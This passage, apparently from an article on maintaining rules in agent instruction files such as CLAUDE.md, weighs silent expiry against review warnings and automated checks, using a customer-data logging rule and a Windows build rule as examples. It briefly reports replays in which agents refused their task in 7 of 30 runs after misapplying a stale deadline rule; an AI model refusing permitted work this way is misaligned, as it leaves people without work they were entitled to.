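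Silent expiry has a serious disadvantage, however, because the agent's behaviour changes on a day when nobody changed the file. The commit history doesn't explain the change, and no reviewer has approved it. A developer who goes back to an old version of the project to investigate a fault would also get different instructions from those that applied at the time. A similar problem spoiled part of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays. The agents saw the current date, concluded that old deadlines were close, and refused the task in 7 of 30 runs because of a rule about deadlines.

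Warnings avoid this but take time. If a team reviews every rule twice a year, a typical file, with 39 rules, needs 78 reviews a year, or three every two weeks. A file with 131 rules needs five a week. Most reviews would find nothing wrong. Ghimire and Damian found that about one path in a hundred became invalid each month, so after six months about 94 out of 100 warnings about paths would be unnecessary. People who see that many will start to renew rules without reading them.

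An automatic check is better than an expiry date for paths and commands because it flags the line when it becomes wrong. Expiry dates make more sense for lines that no program can check, such as a team's preferences or a ban whose original reason may no longer apply.

### A security prohibition and a build command

Suppose a team adds two rules on June 1. The comments are invented, but they use features that CLAUDE.md already has:

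```
<!-- Added 2026-06-01 by Dana after a log exposed home addresses.
     Review by 2026-12-01. Stays in force until Dana's team decides. -->
- Never write customer data to the logs.
```

<!-- Added 2026-06-01 by Lee because the new build fails on Windows.
     Remove when "npm run build" passes there. -->
- Build with "npm run build:old".
```

If both rules expired silently on December 1, the consequences would be very different.

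| | Customer data rule | Build rule |
|---|---|---|
| Still needed in December? | almost certainly | perhaps not, since someone may have fixed the fault |
| If it disappears too early | an agent may log addresses, and no error appears | the build fails on Windows, and the agent sees the error |
| If it stays too long | little harm | agents keep using the old build |
| Can a test settle the matter? | no | yes, by running the new command on Windows |

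The choice can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability that the rule is still needed, L the cost of losing a needed rule, and K the cost of keeping an unneeded one. Silent expiry is cheaper than a warning that nobody answers only if

p × L < (1 − p) × K

In a hypothetical example, the build rule has a 30% chance of still being needed, losing it too early wastes 20 minutes, and keeping it too long wastes 30. Expiry then wastes 6 minutes on average, and keeping the rule wastes 21. The customer data rule has a 95% chance of still being needed, losing it too early leads to a leak that creates 10,000 minutes of work, and keeping it too long wastes one minute. Expiry then creates 9,500 minutes of work on average, while keeping the rule wastes about three seconds.

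Even for the build rule, an automated check is better than an expiry date. The team can have its server try the new command on Windows every week and open a pull request to delete the rule when the command succeeds. A person approves the deletion, and the reason is recorded in the history. The check must confirm that the build produced something, since a command can do nothing and still appear to succeed, as in pyflow.

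The owner of the customer data rule should get a warning, and the rule should stay in force if the owner doesn't reply. Fifty test runs in which an agent logs no addresses don't show that the rule is unnecessary. The agent may be obeying the rule, and without it the agent may log addresses only in an unusual task that the tests don't include. At the December review, Dana's team can still check whether the wording covers a new logging service, and whether a program could now scan the logs for addresses so that protection no longer depends on the agent alone.

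Once the team retires the build rule, it should keep the text and the reason where the next maintainer can find them. *SkillCycle* (2026), a system that manages agents' learned rules, switches a retired rule off but keeps its full text in an archive. Git also preserves deleted lines, but a maintainer has to think to search for them. A short note in the pull request that removed the rule could save Lee's successor from working out the same fix if the new build fails on Windows again in March.
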